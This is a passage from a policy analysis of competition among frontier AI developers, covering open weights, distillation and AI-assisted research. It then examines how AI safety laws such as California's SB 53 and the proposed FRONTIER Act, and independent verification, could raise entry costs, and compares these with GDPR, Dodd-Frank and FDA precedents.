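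On long tasks, a small difference in reliability can decide whether a model is useful. If a job has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 36% of jobs, while one at 95% finishes only 8%. AISI saw something similar in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

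Switching to another developer's model also has a cost. Xu and colleagues model a software company that adapts a developer's model for its own customers. As the company learns that model's strengths and failures, it can adapt models from the same family more cheaply, so a rival's model has to be better or cheaper by enough to make up for the lost experience. The original developer's advantage shrinks when that experience carries over to other models.

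Any given task does become cheap within months, as Goldstein and Salib could reply, but new tasks keep becoming possible. If the same few developers are always the first to offer them, customers will always have few sellers to choose from for the newest tasks. On those tasks, frequent changes of lead between the developers protect buyers more than followers do, while followers provide most of the protection on older tasks.

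### Models that stay in-house

Published lags are measured from a model's release. If a leader finishes a model four months before releasing it, and followers match it four months after the release, the true lag is eight months. OpenAI's chart of an unreleased model shows that there is a delay between finishing a model and releasing it, but not how long that delay usually lasts.

Followers would find it harder to catch up if leaders kept their best models to themselves or sold them only to selected customers. Epoch AI lists this as a limit on how far followers can learn from the leaders' outputs. But a developer that withholds a model has already paid to train it, and gives up sales in the months when no rival model matches it. OpenAI, whose loss in one quarter exceeded its revenue, can hardly afford to do this for long unless its own use of the model makes up for the lost sales.

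### Learning from a rival's outputs

A follower can send a leading model many questions and train its own model on the answers. Developers call this distillation. Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that one actor prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times to find out how it works. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude.

Whether followers could do without it depends on how much it saves them. The leaders' advantage in compute is large. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI, which considers three ways to make up for that:

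- Followers could invent better methods, but the leaders have talented researchers too, and more compute for testing ideas.
- They could copy the leaders' methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. But leaders can also copy followers, especially when the followers publish their weights, and a new training run might take three months even when the method is known.
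- They could distil the leaders' models. This helps followers much more than leaders, and Epoch AI guesses that it cuts the compute they need several-fold, though not tenfold.

Distillation requires only a modest amount of data. Researchers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 model with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. The size of the distilled model matters more. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, not far below R1's 79.8%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Distilled models also tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use, and followers still have to build their own practice environments for reinforcement learning.

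If leaders could stop distillation, followers would fall further behind. If distillation saves a follower two thirds of its compute, losing it would set the follower back about 13 months, assuming the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, unless the follower found a bigger budget. But distillation is hard to block because it uses the same outputs that customers pay for. OpenAI's terms already forbid rivals to train on its outputs, but xAI did so anyway. A developer can close suspicious accounts, but a rival can spread the same questions across thousands of ordinary-looking ones.

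### AI that speeds up research

A leader can use its newest model to help build the next one before followers have anything as good. It can also run more copies, because it has more compute. Suppose a leader and a follower both improve by 14 index points a year and the follower is 8 points behind. If AI doubled only the leader's pace, the gap would reach 22 points after a year, and the follower would need another 19 months to match the score the leader had then.

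Anthropic says Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, but it has found no sustained doubling in the pace of that work. Both can be true because even if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would take 74% as long, so the pace would rise by only 35%. To double the pace that way, Claude would have to do half the work instantly. In practice, Claude's share takes time and human supervision, and experiments still have to wait for compute. The 26% is also a rough figure, because Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work.

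The rise from under 1% is a better reason for concern than the 26% itself. In April 2026 Epoch AI called the benefit to research "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" and expected that to change within a few years. Followers also get help from AI, using their own models or paying for a leader's. The lead grows only if the newest model speeds up research much more than one several months older, or if the leader can afford to run far more AI. There is little evidence of either so far.

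### Who pays for open weights

A developer that publishes its weights gives competitors the product it paid to build. It therefore has to earn money elsewhere, and most ways of doing this depend on its market position.

Meta funded its Llama models with advertising revenue. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg wrote an essay praising open models, but in April 2026 the company introduced its next model, Muse Spark, without downloadable weights. Epoch AI reported at the time that Meta planned "eventually" to offer open versions of its new generation. Alibaba publishes Qwen models and charges customers to run them on its cloud, though it has shown signs of moving towards closed releases. OpenAI keeps its flagship models closed but published the weights of two smaller ones, called gpt-oss, in August 2025.

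Companies also move from closed to open models. After DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models and released the weights of Ernie 4.5. A company that lags has little to lose by releasing its weights and may gain users and attention, but if it catches up, it has more to protect.

Xu and colleagues find a more complicated pattern. In their model, a developer that can't hold on to its customers publishes everything and charges a high fee while it can. Once customers' experience with its model makes them worth keeping, the developer discloses less to make a rival's model harder to adopt. If that experience becomes valuable enough, the developer can open up again, though not completely, and it lowers its fee. Xu and colleagues treat the quality of the underlying AI models as fixed, so their analysis explains when a developer would open up but not whether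 it could afford to stay near the frontier.

Investors pay for much of the rest. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion, and by July it was worth about $65 billion, according to CAISI. The July value is around 600 times its 2025 revenue. Shareholders who pay that much expect large profits later, which are harder to earn if the company gives its weights away. It could charge for hosting its open models, though anyone with enough chips can do the same, or it could keep its best models closed.

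So far, when individual developers have changed their minds about releasing open-weight models, others have taken their place. The supply is more vulnerable to anything that affects all of them at once, such as a fall in share prices, a growing shortage of chips in China, or one of the proposals to restrict open weights. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese developers is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, has said it may be widening. Nobody can withdraw weights that are already public, so today's open-weight models will continue to limit what leaders can charge for today's tasks. Without new releases, however, open-weight models won't limit prices for work that only later models can do.

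## How safety rules can raise the cost of entry

A developer that catches up with the frontier also becomes subject to the safety laws for frontier developers. If compliance cost every developer $50 million a year (an invented figure), that would be 10% of revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million, 1% at $5 billion and 0.1% at $50 billion.

Only the fixed part of a safety law's cost puts small developers at a disadvantage. If a law costs a developer K dollars a year plus a share v of its revenue R, the total as a share of revenue is K/R + v. K/R is larger for developers with less revenue, while v is the same for everyone. The cost of writing a plan to manage catastrophic risks falls mostly under K, because one plan will do whether a thousand people or a billion use the model. The cost of investigating incidents falls mostly under v, because a developer with more users tends to have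 more incidents.

These percentages exaggerate the effect on the number of frontier developers. Compliance adds K to the fixed cost F, so the square-root formula becomes n = √(S/(F + K)). If customers spend $100 billion a year (S) and each developer's other fixed costs are $10 billion (F), the market has room for three developers. Compliance would have to cost each of them more than $1.1 billion a year to reduce that to two. But if F is already $11 billion, the third developer is barely covering its costs, and an extra $112 million is enough to drive it out. Compliance costs alone are too small to produce a monopoly.

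### Four laws already on the books

The American state laws rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks (Broadband Breakfast, *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires large developers to commission compliance audits from independent third parties and publish summaries (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026).

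| Law | Who has the main duties | Main duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Risk framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Safety disclosures, incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
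| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Safeguards, with a yearly independent audit | Signed; audits start on 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Duties apply since August 2025 |

The EU's rules can apply to a newcomer much earlier than the American ones. In Europe, a start-up with no sales has the same main duties as Google once it trains a model with more than 10^25 operations, unless it persuades the European Commission that the model poses no systemic risk. California's law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and reserves its main duties for developers with large revenues.

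CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state AI safety bills, finds that the most demanding bills failed, while the more modest ones that passed require what the industry already does. Leading developers therefore have little new to do. A newcomer has to set up the same practices from scratch, although it can save some work by studying the leaders' published frameworks.

### The FRONTIER Act

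The U.S. House of Representatives' proposed *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, has three tiers. Developers in a higher tier must also meet the duties of the lower tiers. The sums of money are totals over the previous 36 months and include a developer's affiliates.

| Tier | Which developers it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new model; reports of serious incidents within 72 hours |
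| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Risk framework, yearly independent audit, registration and a fee |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Ongoing assessment by a licensed independent verifier, with a report at least every six months |

The yearly audit checks whether a developer has followed its own framework. The licensed verifier has the harder job of judging whether the framework is good enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level.

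An earlier draft, released in June, applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July version lowers the revenue threshold but adds a spending test. It therefore covers well-funded laboratories with modest sales, but not those that have spent billions on research and sold almost nothing.

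The bill is a long way from becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its introduction on 23 July and its referral to two House committees. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the bill's two main sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, is rewriting it and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new session begins on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. According to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate at a Washington panel on 1 December both doubted that Congress would enact a comprehensive AI law within a year.

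### Compliance next to the cost of training

There seems to be no official or independent estimate of what any of these laws costs a developer. The best-known figure in the American debate comes from an economist at the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, who estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which he attributes to faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions and does not measure what a new developer would pay.

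The hypothetical $50 million compliance cost would add only 0.2% to the roughly $25 billion that OpenAI's research and training compute will cost in 2026. A developer that only just counts as large under the FRONTIER Act spends $1 billion on AI over three years, or about $333 million a year. The same $50 million would be 15% of that yearly spending, though a framework and a yearly audit may cost much less.

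Fines can also weigh more on small developers. The bill allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continues. That is about half a percent of Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A developer with $50 million in revenue over three years takes in about $46,000 a day, so the maximum fine for one day of a violation would cost it about three weeks of revenue.

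### Delay, uncertainty and scarce specialists

Delays can hurt a developer more than the expense of audits. A rival House bill, the American AI Security Act, would have the National Security Agency review covered models before release. The review would take 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If followers match a new model four to seven months after its developer finishes it, a 60-day wait would use up 29% to 50% of the developer's lead.

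An established developer can keep selling its previous model while a new one waits for safety review. A start-up whose only model is under review has nothing to sell, and if it spends $100 million a month on staff and reserved chips, a 60-day wait costs it about $200 million. But a review that applies only to the most capable models gives other developers time to catch up.

The same is true of a waiting period that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 30 November. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The leaders would lose some of the advantage of having the best model in-house. Anthropic has also chosen to delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Such a delay is easier for a company with large revenues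 than for one that depends on its next funding round.

Newcomers struggle to plan when it is unclear what a safety rule requires. The FRONTIER Act treats a model's catastrophic risk as acceptable only if the model's expected benefits outweigh it, and reasonable verifiers could disagree about whether a given model qualifies. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, considers this flexibility a strength because Congress does not have to write technical standards that soon go out of date. But a newcomer's investors have to guess what will pass before they fund the model, whereas an established developer can ask its verifier.

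The bill's definitions add to the uncertainty. The 10^26 operations include both the original training and any later fine-tuning (further training to adapt a model). A small company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model could therefore conclude that it counts as a frontier developer, even if its own training used a tiny fraction of that compute. Differences between state laws cause similar problems. Keith reports that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, expects inconsistent requirements to be especially costly for smaller businesses. CCIA's members have an interest in a single national rule, but he is right on this point, since the cost of reading and interpreting fifty laws depends little on a company's size.

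People who understand the safety of frontier models are also scarce. The bill requires auditors to have access to them, and verifiers, government agencies and developers need them too. If the law increases demand faster than new specialists can learn the work, salaries rise, and a start-up may be unable to hire the staff it needs to comply.

### Whether thresholds spare entrants

If thresholds exempt small developers, safety rules may impose costs only on incumbents and so help their challengers. Obernolte says the FRONTIER Act focuses on the largest developers and most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by the commentator amuse, criticizes the bill but accepts that a garage laboratory would not face a federal licensing board on its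 first day. Such an exemption is the opposite of a barrier to entry as Stigler defines it, because newcomers avoid a cost that incumbents bear.

One objection is that a newcomer would lose the exemption on its way to the frontier. It would certainly pass the spending thresholds. A developer spending $32 billion a year, which is what Anthropic appears to spend on everything except serving customers, would reach the $10 billion threshold in under four months.

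Revenue usually comes later, though, as Anthropic's history shows. Its Claude 3 Opus led the Epoch Capabilities Index in March 2024. In the second quarter of 2025 the company took in $787 million, and its revenue over the previous three years was almost certainly still below $5 billion. Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic could therefore have spent more than a year at the frontier before it had to hire a licensed verifier. A developer just past $5 billion in revenue over three years averages about $1.7 billion a year. The invented $50 million is 3% of that, which is burdensome but hardly prohibitive.

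Newcomers would have less time to comply. Existing large developers would have a year from the bill's enactment to publish a framework and hire an auditor, but a developer that crosses the threshold later would have only 90 days. The disadvantage is modest, because a developer can see its three-year totals approaching the threshold and prepare.

A threshold can also discourage growth. Suppose a developer earns a profit of 25 cents on each extra dollar of sales, and crossing a threshold of $500 million in annual sales costs it $50 million a year. It needs another $200 million in sales to make up for the cost, so it is better off staying below $500 million than growing to $650 million. This would matter little to a developer growing as fast as Anthropic, but more to a follower or a specialist that expects to grow slowly. Such a company might also prefer to sell itself to a developer that already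 has auditors and a compliance department, which would leave one fewer independent competitor.

The FRONTIER Act requires a review of its compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years, and lets the Commerce Department raise them but not lower them. Training compute grows so fast that developers far behind the leaders could pass the 10^26 threshold between reviews, though at first they would have only the lowest tier's duties.

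Exemptions matter less if customers, insurers or investors demand the same safeguards from everyone. If OpenAI gives a hospital an independent safety audit of its model, the hospital may ask a start-up for one too. Legal liability could have a similar effect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework in which developers remain liable for severe harms, with no blanket protection for those that follow the rules. An insurer covering that risk would care how dangerous the model is, even if its developer earns little revenue. Exemptions could plausibly fail in this way, but there is little evidence yet that buyers or insurers make such demands of small AI developers.

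### Who will verify the developers

The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a system of private assessors would have to start from scratch. Representative Josh Gottheimer, the lead sponsor of the rival bill, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He has an interest in saying so, but few organisations currently do this work.

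amuse compares the risk to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months, so that the shortage has the effect of a ban. With invented numbers, if three licensed verifiers can each take on two developers, five established developers leave one place open. The next entrant gets it, and the one after that has to wait.

The FRONTIER Act contains several provisions that would ease a shortage:

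- The duty to hire a verifier begins no earlier than a year after the Commerce Department first licenses one with room for a client.
- A verifier can subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, but it remains responsible for the result.
- A licensed verifier is immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by a model it assessed, except where its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This should make it easier for new verifiers to start up and get insurance.
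- Congress's investigators, the Government Accountability Office, must report every year on how many verifiers there are, whether they can meet demand, and what keeps others from entering.

The bill's time limit starts for every very large developer as soon as a single verifier has room for a client. But the bill does not require verifiers to accept clients, and it gives no extra time to a developer that cannot find a verifier. Verifiers may also prefer developers whose systems they have studied for years. They can lose their licence if a model they approved turns out to be inadequately safe, which makes a newcomer with unfamiliar methods a riskier client.

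The July text of the bill would not give verifiers a veto over releases. A developer without a verifier would risk heavy daily fines but could still legally publish its model, so the requirement is not equivalent to a ban. Trahan's planned revision would expand independent verification and let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, which could make a shortage of verifiers matter more.

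Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, expects competing verifiers to improve their methods and be accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition would shorten the wait for verification, but developers could also choose the most lenient verifier. The immunity from lawsuits makes this worse, because losing its licence becomes a verifier's main penalty for careless work. Commerce officials would have to license enough verifiers to avoid delays while rejecting those that are too lenient.

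### Anthropic's deal with Accenture

Developers have started paying for outside evaluation before any law requires it. On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, would place evaluators inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. The evaluators will test Anthropic's models and safeguards, follow its decisions and check whether it keeps its safety commitments.

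Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation* adds the two sums. The $1 billion is not a contract price. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, but neither company has published the fee, and some of Anthropic's $1 billion may go elsewhere.

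Spread evenly over five years, $1 billion is $200 million a year, which is 0.3% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue but 40% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI has said it will give outside evaluators similar access. If large customers come to expect embedded evaluators from every supplier, this voluntary practice could raise the cost of entry even if no law requires it.

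Anthropic's spending may also make evaluation cheaper for later developers. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal is not exclusive and that Accenture will work with other developers. Evaluators trained at Anthropic's expense can then use the same methods on a start-up's model for much less than $200 million a year. Anthropic is also discussing embedded evaluation with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and would use its own funding.

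Stricter independence rules would reduce the number of eligible evaluators. More than 100 researchers signed a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers. Under that standard, Accenture, which helps companies and governments deploy AI, might be ineligible to evaluate some developers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations.

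### Rules that exclude fewer developers

Some proposals would restrict entry far more than any of the laws above. Representative Pramila Jayapal has outlined a system in which an AI company valued at $1 billion or more would need a federal charter, approved by Congress and renewable every ten years. A start-up can reach that value before it has trained a frontier model, and its future would then depend on a vote in Congress. But Broadband Breakfast notes that the plan would also bar chartered companies from owning both computing infrastructure and the AI systems that run on it, which might help developers that now compete with their own cloud provider.

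Tiered disclosure rules exclude far fewer firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. This makes entry easier because a small company that trains one large model does not immediately take on a large company's duties. But a small company can also build a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by applying basic reporting duties to every developer above 10^26 operations and the more expensive duties only to large developers.

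How a government divides fees among developers also affects entry. The bill directs the Commerce Department to recover the cost of registration from large developers but does not specify how to divide it. If the total is $20 million and ten developers share it equally, each pays $2 million. If they pay in proportion to revenue, a developer with 0.5% of the group's revenue pays $100,000.

Publicly funded testing could remove much of the fixed cost. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government-run assessment might be faster and more independent than building a private market. CAISI has already run GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so governments can test open-weight models without charging the developer. Anthropic is paying Accenture for now but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

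A government office can become a bottleneck too. Gottheimer's bill lets a developer release its model if the government doesn't finish testing it by a deadline. This protects entrants from an endless wait, but an understaffed agency could let untested models through.

Shared audit standards would reduce the cost of proving the same thing several times. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the founding framework of the auditing organisation AVERI, proposes four assurance levels, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to catch developers that try to deceive their auditors. A customer could ask a small supplier for the lowest level and reserve the highest for the most capable models. Schruers has suggested building on existing bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.

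The benefit depends on regulators accepting one another's audits. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own duties on audits and incident reports. Trahan's revision would leave stricter state laws in force, so a developer could face federal and Illinois audits with different requirements. Congress could keep those laws and still let a developer submit one audit report to both governments, with an extra chapter for any additional state requirements.

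## What regulation did to concentration in other industries

A fixed compliance cost takes up a larger share of a small firm's revenue than of a large firm's. To measure how much more concentrated an industry becomes as a result, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the regulation, usually by finding similar firms that it didn't cover. Such firms are hard to find in the best-known cases.

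### Website suppliers after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It limits how companies collect and share personal data, with fines of up to 4% of global revenue. Most websites load software from other companies to sell advertisements, count visitors or play videos, and much of that software collects data about visitors.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, scanned 27,303 popular websites 14 times between late May and early December 2018, using a connection that appeared to be in France. A week after the GDPR deadline, the average site had cut its suppliers from 14.5 to 12.4, and sites mostly kept the largest ones. When a site that used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's dropped one of them, it kept Google's in 98.9% of cases. The HHI for all suppliers rose from 146 to 171, equivalent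 to going from 68 equal-sized suppliers to 58. When Google and Facebook are excluded, the HHI fell slightly.

| Type of supplier | HHI before | Change after one week | Change after 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All suppliers | 146 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | 348 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | 1,892 | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | 4,251 | +3.8% | −3.6% |

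*Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) cites the 17% rise as a sign that small firms are increasingly at a disadvantage. But the overall index was back at its old level by December, and of the four largest categories only advertising was still more concentrated. Concentration may have fallen back because regulators fined no one in this sector until the end of 2020, so websites could largely ignore the law.

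The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. The GDPR also covers foreign sites that target people in the EU, so Johnson and colleagues could only compare each site with a single scan of it from before the deadline. About three quarters of the drop came within days of the deadline, which makes another cause unlikely. The December figures are less certain, because sites had been adding suppliers for years and would probably have added more anyway. The index also measures only how many sites a supplier reaches, not its revenue or prices.

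*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2024) compares websites based in the EU with websites based outside it, using 294 sites followed from May 2017 to December 2019. The average number of trackers rose from 16.6 to 22.8 on EU sites and from 9.3 to 19.4 on the others. If the EU sites had added as many trackers as the others, they would have reached 26.7, so the GDPR appears to have left them with about 15% fewer than they would otherwise have had. Suppliers with large market shares account for about 60% of that reduction, although they provided just under half of the trackers on EU sites. On this evidence, the law hurt large suppliers slightly more than small ones.

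The comparison is weak, though, because sites outside the EU started with far fewer trackers and may have been catching up. When Miller and colleagues also accounted for where each site's users were, the estimated cut fell from 3.9 trackers to 1.7.

*Before and after GDPR* (2021) found that trackers from the same few companies remained as common as before in apps on the British Google Play store. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024), however, estimates that the law had reduced weekly visits across 6,387 websites by 5% after three months and 10% after eighteen, with the losses concentrated among the smallest sites. The GDPR may therefore have done more lasting harm to small websites than to small suppliers.

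### Apps that disappeared and apps that never launched

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen et al., 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on the Google Play store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones then fell by 47%.

Janßen and colleagues did not measure concentration, but the departures can't have changed it much. The apps that left had only about 3.3% of all usage. If their users had spread across the remaining apps in proportion to those apps' existing shares, the HHI would have risen by about 7%.

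The fall in new apps matters more. Developers can't easily predict which apps will succeed, so a rule that halves the number of new apps also prevents many successes. Total usage per Android user was 45% lower for apps launched after the GDPR than for earlier launches, and the number of launches fell by almost the same proportion. Established apps therefore faced fewer serious challengers.

Whether the GDPR caused all this is disputed. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) blame Google, which announced in December 2017 that it would require apps to meet newer technical standards and then removed outdated ones. They point out that Apple, which had always cleared out old apps, saw no similar drop. Janßen and colleagues' own figures also make it hard to attribute the departures to the law. Within a year, 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared, compared with 38% to 50% in six countries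 outside the EU, so either the GDPR affected developers everywhere or something else removed most of the apps.

Google's clean-up explains the fall in new apps less well, because launches on Apple's store also halved. But launches on both stores began falling in 2017, possibly because developers were anticipating the law or because the app boom was ending. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Those answers come only from developers who stayed in business. They are good evidence that the law kept some products off the market, but not that the law halved the number of new apps.

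### Small banks and the Dodd-Frank Act

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 tightened regulation of American banks after the financial crisis. Reason's *New study finds that Dodd-Frank has promoted industry consolidation* (2015) reports that Marshall Lux and Robert Greene found that community banks, or small local lenders, lost market share twice as fast after the law as before it. Many of the new rules applied regardless of a bank's size.

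Small banks had been disappearing for decades, however. According to American Banker, the number of banks with less than $100 million in assets fell from 13,000 in 1985 to 2,625 in 2010, or about 6% a year. By 2014 there were fewer than 1,900, a fall of about 8% a year. At the earlier rate, about 2,030 would have remained, so the old trend accounts for all but about 130 of the more than 700 banks that dropped out of this group in those four years.

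Even those 130 can't all be blamed on the law. Banks were still dealing with the aftermath of the crisis and very low interest rates, and a bank that grows past $100 million leaves the group without closing. The Council of Economic Advisers (2016), the White House's economists, found that larger community banks had grown more strongly than the smallest ones since the law passed, and traced the smallest banks' problems to the decades before the crisis. The council was defending its own administration's law, but the earlier figures support its findings.

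The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Small Business Lending Declined after Dodd-Frank Passed* reports that lending to small firms fell behind lending to large ones after the law passed. The gap stopped growing after regulators eased the rules for smaller banks in 2015. This timing is better evidence of the law's effect, because a decline under way since the 1980s would not explain why the gap stopped growing then. The gap did not close, though, so relief that comes several years late may not undo the damage. The lending data also don't show that smaller banks lost market share, since a bank can lend less to small firms without losing any.

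### New medicines after 1962

In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe, the US Congress began requiring companies to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Far fewer new drugs reached the market in the following years.

Regulation was only one possible reason for the fall in new drugs in the United States. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, list five competing hypotheses and compare the United States with other countries to tell them apart. If companies everywhere had run out of easy discoveries, for example, the number of new drugs should have fallen in Britain too.

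Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, also uses Britain as the comparison and groups American companies by how much they spent on research. He finds that FDA regulation devastated smaller companies' research productivity. The largest companies apparently benefited on balance, because they gained sales as competition weakened.

Among these cases, this is the clearest evidence that a safety rule helped large firms at the expense of small ones. The comparison with Britain is imperfect because Britain introduced its own drug safety reviews in the 1960s, which would make the American rules look less harmful than they were. A bigger problem is that anything else that hurt only small American companies would look like an effect of the FDA. Research productivity also doesn't directly measure market share, since a company can keep selling its old drugs for years after it stops discovering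 new ones.

This result can occur even if the regulator favours no one. An official who has reviewed twenty applications from one company knows how reliable its data is, and may reasonably take longer to review a newcomer's first application.

### Compliance cost by size of firm

If compliance were purely a fixed cost, its share of a firm's spending would fall steadily as the firm grew. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic tested this across the American economy in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2023). They estimated the share of a firm's wage bill spent on complying with regulation, using data on the jobs at each workplace and the tasks each job involves. The average share for 2002 to 2014 was between 1.34% and 3.33%.

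As firms get larger, their compliance spending relative to wages first rises and then falls. The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* reports that medium-sized firms, with around 500 employees, spent 47% more relative to wages than small firms and 18% more than large ones. By the same measure, large firms spent about 25% more than small ones. The smallest firms probably spend less because many rules exempt them or regulators enforce the rules less strictly against them.

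This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one rule. It relies on the wage bills of existing firms, so it misses companies that never started because of regulation. The estimate also leaves out work done by outside lawyers and accountants. According to a summary published by the Cato Institute, such advisers make up only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, but a firm too small to employ a lawyer probably depends on them more than the average firm does.

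The pattern suggests that an AI developer may be most disadvantaged when it is too large for the exemptions but still much smaller than the leaders. The percentages don't apply to AI, because frontier developers spend far more on computing relative to wages than most firms do.

### Rules that opened markets

A rule can create demand for a product that established firms don't yet dominate. The GDPR did this for software that websites use to ask visitors for consent. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) reports that before the law one company, Iubenda, served more than 40% of the sites in GDPR countries that used such a tool. Newcomers then quickly eroded its lead, and by the end of 2023 one of them, OneTrust, was the largest provider worldwide with 27.6%.

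This market stayed concentrated after new companies entered. Google launched its own tool in 2020 and soon ranked second worldwide, with a 16.1% share. Johnson and colleagues measured a related category, privacy-compliance suppliers. Its reach more than doubled in 27 weeks, but its HHI rose by over half, to 5,985. The category was so small that a few hundred websites could change the index substantially.

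Other rules are meant to open markets. When AT&T's telephone monopoly was broken up in 1984, local telephone companies had to connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% to under 60% in roughly ten years. Its contribution to the HHI therefore dropped from around 8,100 to less than 3,600, a much larger change than any in the studies of the GDPR. Equal access was not the only cause, because the break-up itself and cheaper fibre-optic cable also helped AT&T's rivals.

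Forced access did less to reduce concentration in local telephone service. A 1996 law made the established companies lease parts of their networks to competitors at regulated prices. Many firms entered the market, but a large number went bankrupt after 2000, when investors stopped funding them.

Number portability, which lets customers keep their telephone number when they change provider, makes it easier for both new companies and the largest company to win customers from other providers. Prices may fall because each provider has to work harder to keep its customers, even if market shares stay the same or become less equal.

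The 1962 amendments made the drug industry harder to enter, but a 1984 law, the Hatch-Waxman Act, made it easier for makers of generics. Before then, they often had to pay for their own clinical trials. The Act still required drugs to be safe and effective, but it let generic makers rely on the original company's trials if they could show that their version worked the same way in the body. Generics grew from about a fifth of American prescriptions to about nine in ten.

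### How far the cases resemble frontier AI

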